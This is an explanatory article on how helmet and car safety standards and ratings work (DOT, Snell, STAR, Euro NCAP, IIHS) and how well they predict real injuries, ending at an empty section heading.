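A motorcycle helmet for road use in the United States must carry a DOT (Department of Transportation) label. The label is the maker's own declaration that the helmet meets Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 218, which the department's road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first issued in 1973. Makers can also apply for the mark of the Snell Foundation, a Californian non-profit with a harder test. Researchers at Virginia Tech, a public university, rate football and bicycle helmets with stars.

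### What the DOT standard tests

Standard 218 has three performance tests, essentially unchanged since 1973 (Bendig and Wietholter, 2026, *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Test Procedures*). The main one measures how well a helmet absorbs a blow. A laboratory fits the helmet to a dummy head and drops them together on a fixed anvil, at about 6 metres per second if the anvil is flat and a little slower if it is rounded. Each of four spots on the helmet takes two blows. The laboratory repeats the test on other samples after heating, chilling or soaking them.

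The head's peak acceleration may not exceed 400 g, or 400 times the acceleration of gravity. Its acceleration may stay above 200 g for no more than 2 milliseconds in total, and above 150 g for no more than 4. In the second test, a 3 kg striker falls 3 metres onto the helmet and must not touch the head inside. The third test loads the chin strap with the weight of 136 kg, and the strap must not break or slip more than 25 mm. The standard has no test for the chin bar of a full-face helmet.

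For helmets that really meet the DOT standard, at least, it is stricter than the 400 g limit alone would make it, because the time limits usually stop a helmet from getting near 400 g. In *Conflicts of Contemporary Motorcycle Helmet Standards*, Thom and Hurt (1992) estimated that a helmet spending exactly 2 milliseconds above 200 g would peak at about 253 g, and no blow that passed their tests exceeded 277 g. Motorcycling writers often criticise the 400 g limit. In *2021 DOT Certified Helmet Performance Testing Update*, for example, Ilminen (2021) contrasts it with a limit of 275 g in the European standard.

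### The federal tests of 2014 to 2019

A DOT helmet can go on sale without independent testing, and its maker need not show that it ran any tests itself. NHTSA tests helmets only after they are on the market. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2015) explains that the agency buys about 40 models a year from ordinary retailers and pays a laboratory about $2,000 to test each one. The laboratory tests therefore cost about $80,000 a year. By comparison, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that 45 makers produce 3.6 million helmets a year and spend about $1.5 million on printing and materials for the required labels.

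Ilminen compiled the results that NHTSA published on its website. The number of helmets tested was usually below 40.

| Year | Helmets tested | Failed on performance | Failed on anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| 2015 | 33 | 16 | 19 |
| 2016 | 24 | 9 | 13 |
| 2017 | 34 | 10 | 17 |
| 2018 | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| 2019 | 25 | 9 | 19 |
| Total | 167 | 72 (43%) | 105 (63%) |

webBikeWorld's *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Is Now 43 Percent* and RideApart's *DOT Helmet Failure Rate Increases To 43 Percent* both reported that 63% of the helmets failed on labelling. This seems to be a misreading, since 105 is the number that failed on anything at all. Ilminen's yearly figures add up to about 70 labelling failures, or 42%, and more than half of those helmets also failed on performance.

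The share of substandard helmets on American roads may differ from 43%, because NHTSA chooses which models to test and may well choose those it already suspects. If 13% of all models were bad and the agency were five times as likely to pick a bad model as a good one, about 43% of its sample would fail. The figures also give an obscure model the same weight as a bestseller. One reader of webBikeWorld went through the 2019 results and reported that all nine performance failures were half-shell helmets, which cover only the top of the head, and that five came from a single brand.

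For the same reason, the figures cannot establish a trend. Motorcyclist's *Eight Motorcycle Helmets Failed 2004 DOT Testing* (2005) reports that only 8 of 42 models failed on performance in 2004. In 2020, only 1 of 16 did. Helmets may have become worse and then better, or NHTSA may have changed how it chose which ones to test.

Even a biased sample can show that self-certification let dozens of substandard helmets reach the shops. Riders can't tell which ones, because good and bad helmets carry the same label. Enforcement was also slow. Ilminen counted 53 investigations and 12 recalls over the six years. Ultimate Motorcycling's *NHTSA Helmet Regulation Is A Failure* (2023) describes a helmet that failed the impact test in all four conditions in 2021 and was still "under review" two years later, with no recall listed.

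Spot checks can miss bad helmets too. Bendig and Wietholter chose six models for their research partly because those models had passed federal compliance tests. Makers later recalled two of the six, both for strap problems and one also for weak protection against penetration. On one of the recalled models, the straps came apart in four of five research tests.

### Novelty helmets and the 2011 label rule

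Some riders wear "novelty" helmets, thin shells that sellers describe as unfit for road use. These helmets failed all or almost all of NHTSA's performance tests. Until 2013 the official label was just the letters "DOT". Sellers offered stickers with the same letters, claiming they stood for "Doing Our Thing", and a rider could put one on a novelty helmet to satisfy a state helmet law.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Motorcycle Helmets* (2011) changed the label, which since May 2013 has had to show the maker's name or brand, the exact model, and the words "FMVSS No. 218" and "CERTIFIED" alongside "DOT". The agency estimated the extra cost at 2 cents a helmet. It expected only 5 to 10% of novelty-helmet users in states with universal helmet laws to switch to a proper helmet, which it thought would save the equivalent of 22 to 75 lives.

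The rule had a gap because state laws set no limit on a helmet's age, so a rider with the old three-letter sticker could say that the helmet was made before 2013. In 2015 NHTSA proposed that every helmet should also pass simple checks of liner thickness and firmness, which a police officer could do with hand tools. To support the proposal, it cited a study of injured riders at a Baltimore trauma centre, in which 28 of 50 riders in novelty helmets had head injuries (56%), compared with 37 of 194 in certified helmets (19%). NHTSA acknowledged that these rates do not measure the true protective effect, because the sample was limited and the study did not account for how many riders use each kind of helmet.

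The agency dropped the plan in May 2025. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 218; Motorcycle Helmets; Withdrawal* (2025) cites doubts about the tools and the criteria, and says that no new rule is likely soon. The 2011 label requirement is still in force. It makes forgery harder, but a label that looks genuine still shows only the manufacturer's own claim that the helmet meets the standard.

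### How Snell certifies

Friends of William "Pete" Snell, a racing driver who died of head injuries, incorporated the Snell Foundation in 1957. Under its *2025R Standard for Protective Headgear* (2024), a maker submits samples, which the foundation's own laboratory tests to destruction. If they pass, the maker signs a contract and buys Snell decals for its helmets. For a helmet to keep its certificate, the foundation must continue to test samples that it draws at random from dealers and distributors, so that they come from the same supply as the helmets in shops.

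Snell sets a harder test than the legal minimum and, unlike that minimum, does not rely on the maker's word. Its mark is pass/fail, so it does not rank the helmets that pass.

Helmet makers pay for Snell certification. When a writer in the *New York Times* described Snell in 2009 as "financed by helmet makers", the Snell Memorial Foundation replied that it received no direct support and that its only revenue came from charges for testing and labels. Both descriptions are fair. The foundation has no shareholders, but it would lose its income if makers stopped wanting the mark, a problem common to certifiers that depend on their clients' fees. In 2025 it also joined the industry's trade association, the Motorcycle Industry Council, to learn more about riders, according to the council's *MIC RideReport* (2025).

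### When two standards conflict

Thom and Hurt, at the University of Southern California, found that helmets with the Snell mark often failed the DOT tests, even though Snell's standard is the harder one. They tested 36 helmets under the conditions most likely to cause failure. Twenty-four of these, two each of 12 models, carried both labels, and the researchers tested them to the critical parts of both standards. Fourteen failed at least one DOT requirement, ten failed at least one Snell requirement and five failed both. Five of the 24 passed everything. The other 12 helmets carried only the DOT label and faced only the DOT tests, which five of them failed.

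Every DOT failure occurred because the head spent more than 2 milliseconds above 200 g. This happened in 27 of 96 blows to the helmets with both labels (28%) and 10 of 96 blows to the DOT-only helmets (10%).

A helmet's hard shell spreads a blow over the foam liner, which cushions the head by crushing. Snell dropped helmets from about ten feet onto a rounded anvil, which concentrates the force on a small area. Without a very stiff shell and usually a dense liner, the foam there crushes completely and the head stops almost at once. On a flat surface, however, a stiff shell spreads the blow over so much foam that it hardly crushes, and the head stops more abruptly than it needs to.

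Two helmets in the sample show the conflict. One had very soft foam and passed the DOT tests easily, with every peak at 200 g or less, but failed on the first Snell blow. The other, with foam more than twice as dense, passed the Snell tests but failed all four DOT blows.

Thom and Hurt then dropped 30 more helmets onto a flat anvil to imitate real crashes. Earlier research on 900 motorcycle accidents had found that riders mostly hit flat surfaces, usually the road, and that a six-foot drop was at least as severe as about 90% of the impacts. From that height, the DOT-only helmets averaged 189 g and those with both labels 210 g. From ten feet, about the 99th percentile of severity, the averages were 254 g and 251 g, so the Snell helmets had no real advantage on a flat surface even in a very hard blow. They did better in hard blows against rounded objects, where Thom and Hurt expected most DOT-only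 helmets to fail.

Snell helmets therefore offered more protection than DOT-only helmets in one kind of accident and somewhat less in a more common kind. The accident research found no difference in how well the two protected riders, but it included only 355 helmets. If one impact in a hundred is severe enough for Snell's extra strength to matter, the study would have contained only three or four such impacts and could easily have missed a real benefit.

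The laboratory sample was small, and the researchers chose the hardest conditions, so the failure rates do not apply to all helmets of the time. Still, ten of 24 helmets with a Snell label failed Snell's own requirements, though testing before sale should have made such failures rare. Thom and Hurt urged Snell to enforce its standard more diligently, to include the DOT requirements in it, and to lower the permitted acceleration instead of making the test blows ever harder.

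Their findings are also relevant to a proposal by Ilminen, who wants NHTSA to accept helmets with a Snell, European or racing certificate as legal without the DOT label. Legal status would then depend on a test before sale instead of the manufacturer's own claim of compliance. But a higher tier can safely replace the legal minimum only if its test covers everything the minimum covers, which Snell's test did not do in 1992.

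### The dispute over stiffness

The argument reached the wider public in June 2005, when the magazine *Motorcyclist* published "Blowing the Lid Off" (reproduced in Bikernet's *Motorcycle Helmet Performance*). The magazine had tested helmets side by side on flat surfaces and ranked the DOT-only helmets first. It argued that Snell helmets were too hard and passed on too much of the impact.

The Snell Memorial Foundation's *Technical Response* (2005) disputed that ranking. The foundation argued, and its current standard repeats, that nobody can know in advance how hard a rider's head will hit or whether the surface will be flat. On this view, the best general-purpose helmet combines the stiffest possible shell with a liner that keeps the head's deceleration within tolerable limits. The strength of this argument depends on what deceleration is tolerable. If a healthy adult recovers from a 210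 g blow much as from a 190 g one, the extra stiffness does little harm and may save a life in a rare crash. If the added acceleration causes lasting brain injuries, those injuries could outweigh the lives saved, because ordinary crashes are much more common.

Snell's next standard, M2010, took effect in October 2009 and moved towards the critics' position. It cut the highest permitted acceleration from 300 g to 275 g (Ford, 2009, *The New Snell M2010 Helmet Standard*). It also replaced the 5 kg dummy head used for every helmet size with heads from 3.1 to 6.1 kg, according to *New World Standard?* (Conner, 2009). This mattered most for riders with small heads, because the old test had required their helmets to be stiff enough for a 5 kg head. If a liner exerts enough force to give a 5 kg head 200 g, the same force would give a 3.1 kg head more than 320 g.

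Ford credited *Motorcyclist* and other critics with the changes. webBikeWorld's *Snell 2010 Standard* attributed them mostly to the rise of ECE 22-05, the compulsory European standard. Snell had a commercial reason to care about that standard, since helmets built to Snell's previous one did not meet it and makers could not legally sell them in Europe for road use. Motorcycle & Powersports News reported that Snell's Ed Becker expected M2010 helmets to pass the European test, while a representative of the helmet maker Shoei said the company still built two different versions.

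According to Start Riding's *Protect Your Head Part 2*, the Japanese maker Arai said its helmets had passed both the old and the new Snell tests with no change in manufacture, whereas Bell had to produce a new version of one of its models. The old standard evidently allowed helmets to be very stiff but did not require it.

In the M2020 standard, Snell divided its mark in two, acknowledging that a single harder test could not serve both the American and European markets. M2020D kept the existing test and suited helmets for the American market, while M2020R changed the impact tests to fit the European rules. The 2025 version of the R standard also includes a glancing blow against a surface tilted at 45 degrees, which measures how much a helmet limits twisting of the head.

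Britain chose to grade helmets instead. SHARP, a government scheme, runs further tests on helmets that already meet the European standard and awards one to five stars for how well they reduce the risk of death. It had rated more than 500 models by 2024. MCN's *Inside story SHARP* (2024) reports that some well-known brands did badly in the first years, a result that a pass/fail mark would have hidden.

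### The STAR formula

Virginia Tech's ratings deal directly with the question that divided Snell and its critics, namely how much weight a rare, severe blow should have against many lighter ones. Rowson and Duma (2011) set out the method in *Development of the STAR Evaluation System for Football Helmets*. The name is short for Summation of Tests for the Analysis of Risk. In its simplest form the score is:

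STAR = Σ (E × R)

E is the number of times a player can expect a given type of impact in a season, and R is the risk that one such impact gives a player wearing that helmet a concussion. The laboratory hits the helmet in several places and at several severities, measures the acceleration of the dummy head, and converts it into a risk. It then multiplies each risk by the expected number of impacts of that type and adds up the results to get the score, with lower scores being better.

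Rowson and Duma used data from sensors in college players' helmets to estimate the expected impacts, and assumed 1,000 a season. In their original risk curve, the chance of concussion rises steeply, from about 1% at a peak acceleration of 100 g to 10% at 150 g and 50% at 192 g.

The following example uses invented risks for a softer and a stiffer helmet.

| Type of impact | Number per season | Risk in softer helmet | Expected concussions | Risk in stiffer helmet | Expected concussions |
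|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 900 | 0.005% | 0.045 | 0.02% | 0.18 |
| Moderate | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Severe | 10 | 4% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.20 |
| STAR score | | | 0.535 | | 0.65 |

The softer helmet gets the better score, although it is twice as risky in a severe impact. But if the player takes 30 severe impacts and 880 light ones, the softer helmet scores about 1.33 and the stiffer one 1.05, where lower is better. A STAR score is therefore valid only for players whose impacts resemble those in the formula, and a score based on college players may rank helmets wrongly for children.

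The laboratory launched its bicycle ratings in 2018 with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They use the same kind of sum with different impacts. The helmets strike a slanted surface because cyclists usually hit the road at an angle, and the risk depends on both how fast the head rotates and its straight-line acceleration. The federal minimum for bicycle helmets limits only straight-line acceleration, to 300 g. Football helmets have no comparable federal standard. Leagues and schools instead require them to pass a private standards body's pass-fail test.

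### Concussions on the field

A laboratory score is useful only if it predicts injuries. *Can Helmet Design Reduce the Risk of Concussion in Football?* (Rowson, Duma and colleagues, 2014) compared the Riddell VSR4, which had received one star in Virginia Tech's first ratings, with the newer Riddell Revolution, which had received four.

The researchers used records from 1,833 players at eight American colleges between 2005 and 2010. Sensors in the helmets counted every impact, so the researchers could account for some players taking more hits than others. Players in the VSR4 had 27 concussions in 322,725 impacts, or 8.4 per 100,000. Those in the Revolution had 37 in 958,719, or 3.9 per 100,000. The risk per impact was about 54% lower in the Revolution, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 72%.

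This evidence is stronger than that for most safety marks because it concerns injuries and not only test results. But nobody assigned the helmets at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age, position or medical history. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the study included only 64 concussions. The study compared a one-star helmet with a four-star one, so it does not show whether five stars are better than four.

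McGuine and colleagues (2014) found a less encouraging result in a larger group of younger players. Among 2,081 high-school players in Wisconsin, the concussion rate was almost the same, about 9%, whether they wore Riddell, Schutt or Xenith helmets. This suggests that choosing by brand achieves little, and that any benefit from choosing among ordinary modern helmets is smaller than the gap between the VSR4 and the Revolution. It does not refute the ratings, because each brand sold models of varying quality.

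### Crowding at five stars and the football league's ban

In 2011 only one of the ten football helmets in Virginia Tech's first list earned five stars. A year later there were three, and five stars eventually became a common grade for new adult models. The original cut-off was a fixed score of 0.3, so every maker could meet it by getting below that number. This bunching at the top, which has also happened with car ratings, was partly a success, since makers had redesigned their helmets to score well. But it made the stars less useful for comparing helmets. Virginia Tech also publishes the scores, so buyers can still compare two five-star helmets, though a small difference may mean little on the field.

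In 2018 the laboratory changed its football helmet test. It replaced the drop tower with a pendulum and began including the head's rotation in its estimate of risk. It also adopted a new scoring scale with new cut-offs, so a helmet's old and new star ratings were not comparable. Such a change restores some of the rating's ability to distinguish between products, but it penalises makers who designed for the old test and can confuse buyers who remember the old rating.

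Since 2015, the National Football League (NFL) and its players' union have commissioned their own yearly helmet tests rather than leave the choice of helmet to the star ratings. The tests imitate the impacts of professional games, and the league and union use them to rank helmets. The ranking was only advice at first, but in 2018 they banned ten models. The ban on six took effect immediately, while players who had worn any of the other four in 2017 could keep them for one more season.

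The share of players wearing helmets from the top-ranked group rose from 41% in 2017 to 74% in 2018. Recorded concussions in practices and games fell 24%, from 281 to 214. The league also changed its kickoff rules that year and began penalising players who lowered their heads to hit an opponent, so the helmets can account for only part of the fall. Concussions rose slightly in 2019, to 224.

The ban changed behaviour much faster than advice had. Every banned helmet had passed the sport's basic test, and for three years players had been free to ignore the rankings. Those who did often preferred a helmet they were used to. The league could also tighten its requirement as better models appeared, without waiting for the basic standard to change. The league warns that its rankings may not hold for college, school or youth football, where players are lighter and hit each other at different speeds.

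## Crash-test ratings in Europe and the United States

American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, just as helmet makers do with their helmets. In Europe, a public authority must approve each model before it goes on sale. Both markets have programmes that put new cars through harder tests than the law requires and publish the grades. The US government began its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1979. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, started rating cars in crash tests in 1995, and Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997.

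### How Euro NCAP works

Euro NCAP, a consortium of transport ministries, motoring clubs, insurers' associations and research institutes, gives each car between zero and five stars. It defines a zero-star car as one that meets the legal standards but lacks critical modern safety technology, so a car has to exceed the legal minimum to earn even one star.

The consortium selects new and popular models every year, and each member organisation sponsors at least one test, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Manufacturers often request ratings for their own models, and the tests are the same whoever sponsors them. Euro NCAP tests the best-selling version of a car, typically with only the safety equipment standard across the EU. It may buy the car anonymously from a dealer, collect it from the factory or pick it at random from production. Buying from a dealer gives the best protection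 against tampering, because a manufacturer that knew which car the laboratory would crash could prepare it specially.

Euro NCAP can test a car without being asked, so a carmaker has much less power than a helmet maker to keep a popular model unrated. About 90% of new cars sold have a valid rating, and buyers therefore seldom have to guess what a missing one means. A helmet may lack the Snell mark because it failed the test or because its maker never applied, and the rider can't tell which.

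The test protocols are public, so carmakers know in advance which barrier the car will hit, at what speed, and how many stars each score earns. They can design for a particular rating from the start, which is the purpose of the scheme, but they can also design too narrowly for the tests.

### The American raters

NHTSA, the agency that enforces the helmet standard, runs the US government's programme with public money. Its tests started as harder versions of the legal ones. In the side-impact test, a barrier on wheels hits the car at about 62 km/h, 8 km/h faster than in the legal test and with about a third more energy. Since 2007 carmakers have had to print the government's star ratings on the price sticker in a new car's window.

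IIHS grades cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. The insurers who pay for its tests also pay for injuries and damage after real crashes. They benefit only if the ratings reduce those costs, so they have a reason to check that the tests predict what happens on the road. Neither American programme depends on carmakers' fees, whereas Euro NCAP allows carmakers to pay for tests of their own cars.

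### Whether stars predict survival

Fewer people might die in five-star cars simply because careful drivers buy them. Lie and Tingvall (2002) addressed this possibility in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* by comparing the two drivers in each of almost 16,000 two-car crashes in Sweden from 1994 to 2000.

The method counts the collisions that injured both drivers (a), only the driver of the rated car (b), and only the other driver (c). The relative risk for the driver of the rated car is:

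R = (a + b) / (a + c)

Suppose that collisions involving four-star cars injured both drivers in 100 cases, only the driver of the four-star car in 250, and only the other driver in 400. R is then (100 + 250)/(100 + 400), or 0.7. If the figures for two-star cars were 100, 400 and 400, R would be 1, and the four-star cars would be 30% safer. Careful drivers have fewer collisions, but that reduces all three counts in the same proportion, so R doesn't change. Both drivers are also in the same crash, so a more severe crash raises the risk of injury for both.

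Lie and Tingvall found that, for severe and fatal injuries, cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating, but they found no significant difference for minor injuries. They also cautioned that the relationship might be weaker for individual models, so the stars may be a less reliable guide to choosing between two particular cars than these averages suggest.

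The design does not control for the cars' weight. When two cars collide head-on, the lighter one changes speed more. If a car of 1,800 kg and a car of 1,200 kg meet at a combined speed of 100 km/h and stay together, the heavy car's speed changes by 40 km/h and the light car's by 60. The Swedish researchers adjusted for weight, and the adjustment matters a good deal. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer, in *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, reproduce German estimates of the share of drivers in injury crashes who died or were seriously injured. Before adjusting for weight, the share was 12.7% in two-star cars and 9.2% in four-star cars, or 28% lower. After the adjustment, the shares were 12.2% and 10.1%, or 17% lower, so weight accounted for more than a third of the stars' apparent benefit.

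A very stiff car can also look safer than it is for road users as a whole, because injuring the other driver more often raises c and lowers R even if the car's own driver is no better off. The pairing also doesn't remove differences in age, health or seat-belt use between the two drivers, and it doesn't cover cars that hit trees.

Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, in *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, repeated the Swedish comparison in 2019 with more than 100,000 crashes, including many cars with five stars. Their relative risks for drivers, as Bäumer and colleagues give them, were:

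| Stars for protecting adults | Any injury | Serious or fatal injury | Fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Drivers of five-star cars had a 22% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than drivers of two-star cars, and a 40% lower risk of death (plus or minus 16 percentage points). An earlier Swedish study from 2010 had put the reduction in risk of death at 68%, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Drivers of three-star and four-star cars had almost the same risk of death.

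Bäumer and colleagues criticise the analysis because the cars that collided with five-star models differed in weight from those that collided with two-star models, so the two groups were not measured against the same standard. They also say that the analysis did not make full use of the pairing and so may underestimate the benefit of extra stars.

These studies used the star rating for adult occupant protection. Since 2009 the overall rating has also covered children, pedestrians and driver-assistance technology, so the Swedish results do not confirm that five stars overall mean a 40% lower risk of death. For the wider rating, Bäumer and colleagues estimated that a 1% rise in a safety index for the whole German car fleet was associated with a fall of about 0.7% in accident costs. This is weaker evidence than the paired collisions because many other things that affect accidents could have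 changed over the same years.

### The insurers' side-impact test

IIHS introduced a side-impact test in 2003. A 1,500 kg barrier with a front shaped like that of an SUV or pickup truck hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the ratings with driver deaths in American crashes from 2000 to 2009. Using a version of the rating that covered only the driver, they found 347 driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes for cars rated poor, 190 for marginal, 136 for acceptable and 92 for good.

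In this study, Teoh and Lund adjusted statistically for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, rather than pairing drivers. After these adjustments, drivers of good-rated cars were 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Careful driving could still explain some of the gap if careful drivers have milder crashes or wear seat belts more often. Both researchers worked for the institute whose test they were assessing. But the difference is large enough that some bias would be unlikely to account for all of it.

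Every car in the study had standard side airbags for the head and torso, so the result shows a benefit beyond that of the airbags. No car earned a good rating in the test without head-protecting airbags, but some cars that had them still did badly, so a checklist of safety features would not have shown the difference. The grade for the strength of the car's structure was most closely related to survival, and a buyer cannot see structural strength in a showroom.

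### Buyers and designers

The ratings could have saved lives by steering buyers towards safer models or by leading carmakers to build safer ones. The evidence that carmakers changed their designs is much stronger. In the first year of the IIHS side test, 17% of the vehicles tested earned a good rating. By 2010, all tested vehicles did. Teoh and Lund add that federal rules and a commitment by carmakers to fit side airbags also contributed.

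According to the institute's account in Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, makers responded by designing with the tests in mind because they know that consumers consult the ratings before buying. This could be true even if ratings hardly affect sales from year to year. If every maker expects to lose customers over a bad grade, all of them will try to avoid one. Once they succeed, few models will have grades bad enough to show how many customers would have left.

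Some large buyers require a minimum rating. Since 2011, for example, the Australian government has required five stars from the local programme for new passenger cars in its fleet. The maker of a four-star car knows it will lose sales to such buyers, but it can only guess how private customers will react.

European carmakers resisted the ratings at first. According to the European Commission, the industry claimed that the criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars for occupant protection. Cars began earning four stars in July 1997, within months of that claim, and in 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first to earn five. Renault and others then used the stars in their advertising. The industry's error is a reason to treat similar objections to other demanding standards with some caution.

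Makers did much less for pedestrians, whose protection does not directly benefit the car's buyer. At one point, when five stars for occupant protection were typical, only one car had earned four stars for pedestrian protection and fewer than 7% had earned three. In 2009 Euro NCAP combined the separate ratings and set minimum scores for each area, so a car that protected pedestrians badly could no longer get top marks overall. Makers who wanted a top rating to attract buyers concerned with their own safety now had to protect pedestrians too. Pedestrian protection then improved noticeably. A German study of 7,576 accidents, which Bäumer and colleagues review, found that a pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points in the pedestrian test was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car with 5 points.

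Euro NCAP made a similar change for smaller cars in 2020. What Car?'s *Euro NCAP makes biggest changes to crash tests in a decade* reports that a new frontal test penalises large cars that are too stiff. The test addresses the weakness in the paired comparison, where a car could appear safer by doing more harm to the other driver.

### Designing to the test

By 2012 nearly every car earned a good rating in the older IIHS frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. But people were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS introduced a "small overlap" test, in which the outer 25% of the car's front on the driver's side hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The barrier often misses the main beams that absorb a frontal impact, so the passenger compartment takes most of the force.

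Only about 10% of the vehicles earned a good rating at first and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Automakers soon improved their results, but some had strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal, and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor.

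The rating accurately described the driver's side, but buyers could reasonably have assumed that it applied to the whole car, because nothing on the outside suggested that the two sides differed. In 2017 the institute began to rate the passenger side as well, and by 2023 virtually every vehicle earned a good rating on both. The additional test closed the gap that the original one had encouraged makers to leave, but passengers in cars sold between the introduction of the two tests did not benefit.

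Even a narrow test can save lives. The 2023 IIHS study found that drivers of vehicles with a good small-overlap rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles with a poor one. This figure covers all frontal crashes, because federal records do not identify the small-overlap ones. An earlier study had found that about a quarter of serious frontal crashes in well-rated cars were small-overlap crashes. If these crashes also made up a quarter of the deaths and the whole benefit came from them, the risk of death in them would have fallen by nearly half.

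Carmakers can also stop improving once they reach the top grade. In a paper on the need for a harder side test, Mueller cites an analysis showing that better crash measurements go with a lower risk of death, regardless of where the grade thresholds are set. A car that narrowly earns "good" is therefore probably less safe than one that earns it easily, though both get the same label. In 2021 IIHS introduced a side test in which a barrier of about 1,900 kg hits the car at 60 km/h, with 82% more energy than in the old test. Only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested this way was rated "good".

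### Crowding at the top and the 2026 revision

US star ratings similarly became much less useful for telling cars apart. By the mid-2000s, the great majority of rated American models had four or five stars. NHTSA made the tests harder from the 2011 model year, and in 2024 it announced further additions, including blind-spot warning and automatic braking for pedestrians. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the agency then postponed these additions to the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published its procedures for the pedestrian crash tests.

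Euro NCAP rated 437 models between 2009 and 2019. Bäumer and colleagues count 305 with five stars (70%), 75 with four (17%) and only seven with fewer than three. The annual average varied between 4.3 and 4.8 stars and did not rise steadily, even though cars were becoming safer, because Euro NCAP made the tests harder at about the rate that makers improved their cars. Five stars therefore indicated a safer car in 2019 than in 2009, and a buyer who compared an old car with a new one by their stars could be badly misled.

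Euro NCAP now updates its criteria every three years and lets each rating expire after six, even if the car has not changed. Regular updates give carmakers time to plan and prevent a single large change from making all the old ratings look wrong at once. Carmakers must also keep spending on improvements, or they lose stars even if their cars get no worse.

The largest recent change was Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol, which has four parts: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. According to Euro NCAP's *A new benchmark for vehicle safety* (2026), the organisation now drives cars on public roads for about 2,000 km to see how well the cars recognise speed limits, gives credit for physical buttons in place of touchscreens, and checks whether rescuers can open electric door handles. It also uses simulations and extra tests to assess protection for people of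 different sizes.

So far the change has not widened the spread of star ratings. The first two cars, tested in July, both earned five stars. Three of four did in September (Euro NCAP, 2026), and nine of ten did in November, all except the Nissan Leaf (Hesse, 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). That makes 14 of 16 cars, or 88%, a higher share than in the decade to 2019. These early cars may not be typical, since makers had time to prepare and can request tests for models that are ready. But a harder test separates products only if some of them miss the top grade, and publishing the criteria well in advance makes that less likely.

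The percentages behind the stars show differences between cars with the same rating. Among the five-star cars from July and September, scores for crash avoidance ranged from 72% to 89%. The Geely E2 had the lowest score because its automatic braking worked well in some situations and poorly in others.

The fourth car in September, the Cupra Raval, earned four stars with standard equipment and five with an optional safety pack, which raised its crash-avoidance score from 66% to 77%. Since 2016 Euro NCAP has allowed double ratings if the maker sells the pack separately and enough buyers choose it. Double ratings give people who can't afford the full equipment another choice, but they also let a maker advertise five stars for a model that many customers will buy without the safety pack.

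### Emergency braking, from stars to law

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. IIHS began grading such systems in 2013, and Euro NCAP gave credit for them in its star ratings from 2014. At that time, no law in Europe or the United States required them in ordinary cars. SWOV's *Safe passenger cars* notes that makers had already fitted many safety features to many models before they became compulsory.

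In March 2016 twenty carmakers, with more than 99% of the American market, promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would make emergency braking standard on almost all new light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA said the pledge would achieve this three years sooner than a regulation could. All twenty had met the pledge by the end of 2023. But the standard was low. A system could qualify by slowing the car somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 mph, and it did not have to recognise pedestrians.

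Despite the pledge, Congress ordered the Department of Transportation in 2021 to set a minimum standard, and NHTSA issued one in May 2024. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians by day and night, and brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with another vehicle is imminent (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA expected it to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

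The carmakers that had volunteered to meet the easier standard opposed the stricter rule through their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. The agency accepted some of the requests in November 2024 but left the rule largely unchanged, and the association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

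The deadline for large makers is still September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to September 2031. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is formally published. NHTSA says in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that emergency braking is now standard on almost all light vehicles, but that 2025 models still had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

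The pledge thus put basic emergency braking in nearly every new car before any federal requirement took effect, and it ended the argument that the technology was impractical in itself. The remaining dispute is about how well the brakes must work. Safety at night and at higher speeds still depends on what makers choose to provide, and on whether the ratings give them a reason to provide it.

The European Union moved faster. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 required emergency braking for other vehicles in new models from July 2022 and in all new cars from July 2024. It required the systems to detect pedestrians and cyclists too, from July 2024 in new models and from July 2026 in all new cars. Euro NCAP has meanwhile started testing braking for motorcycles and at junctions.

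## Crash-test ratings in countries with weak car-safety law

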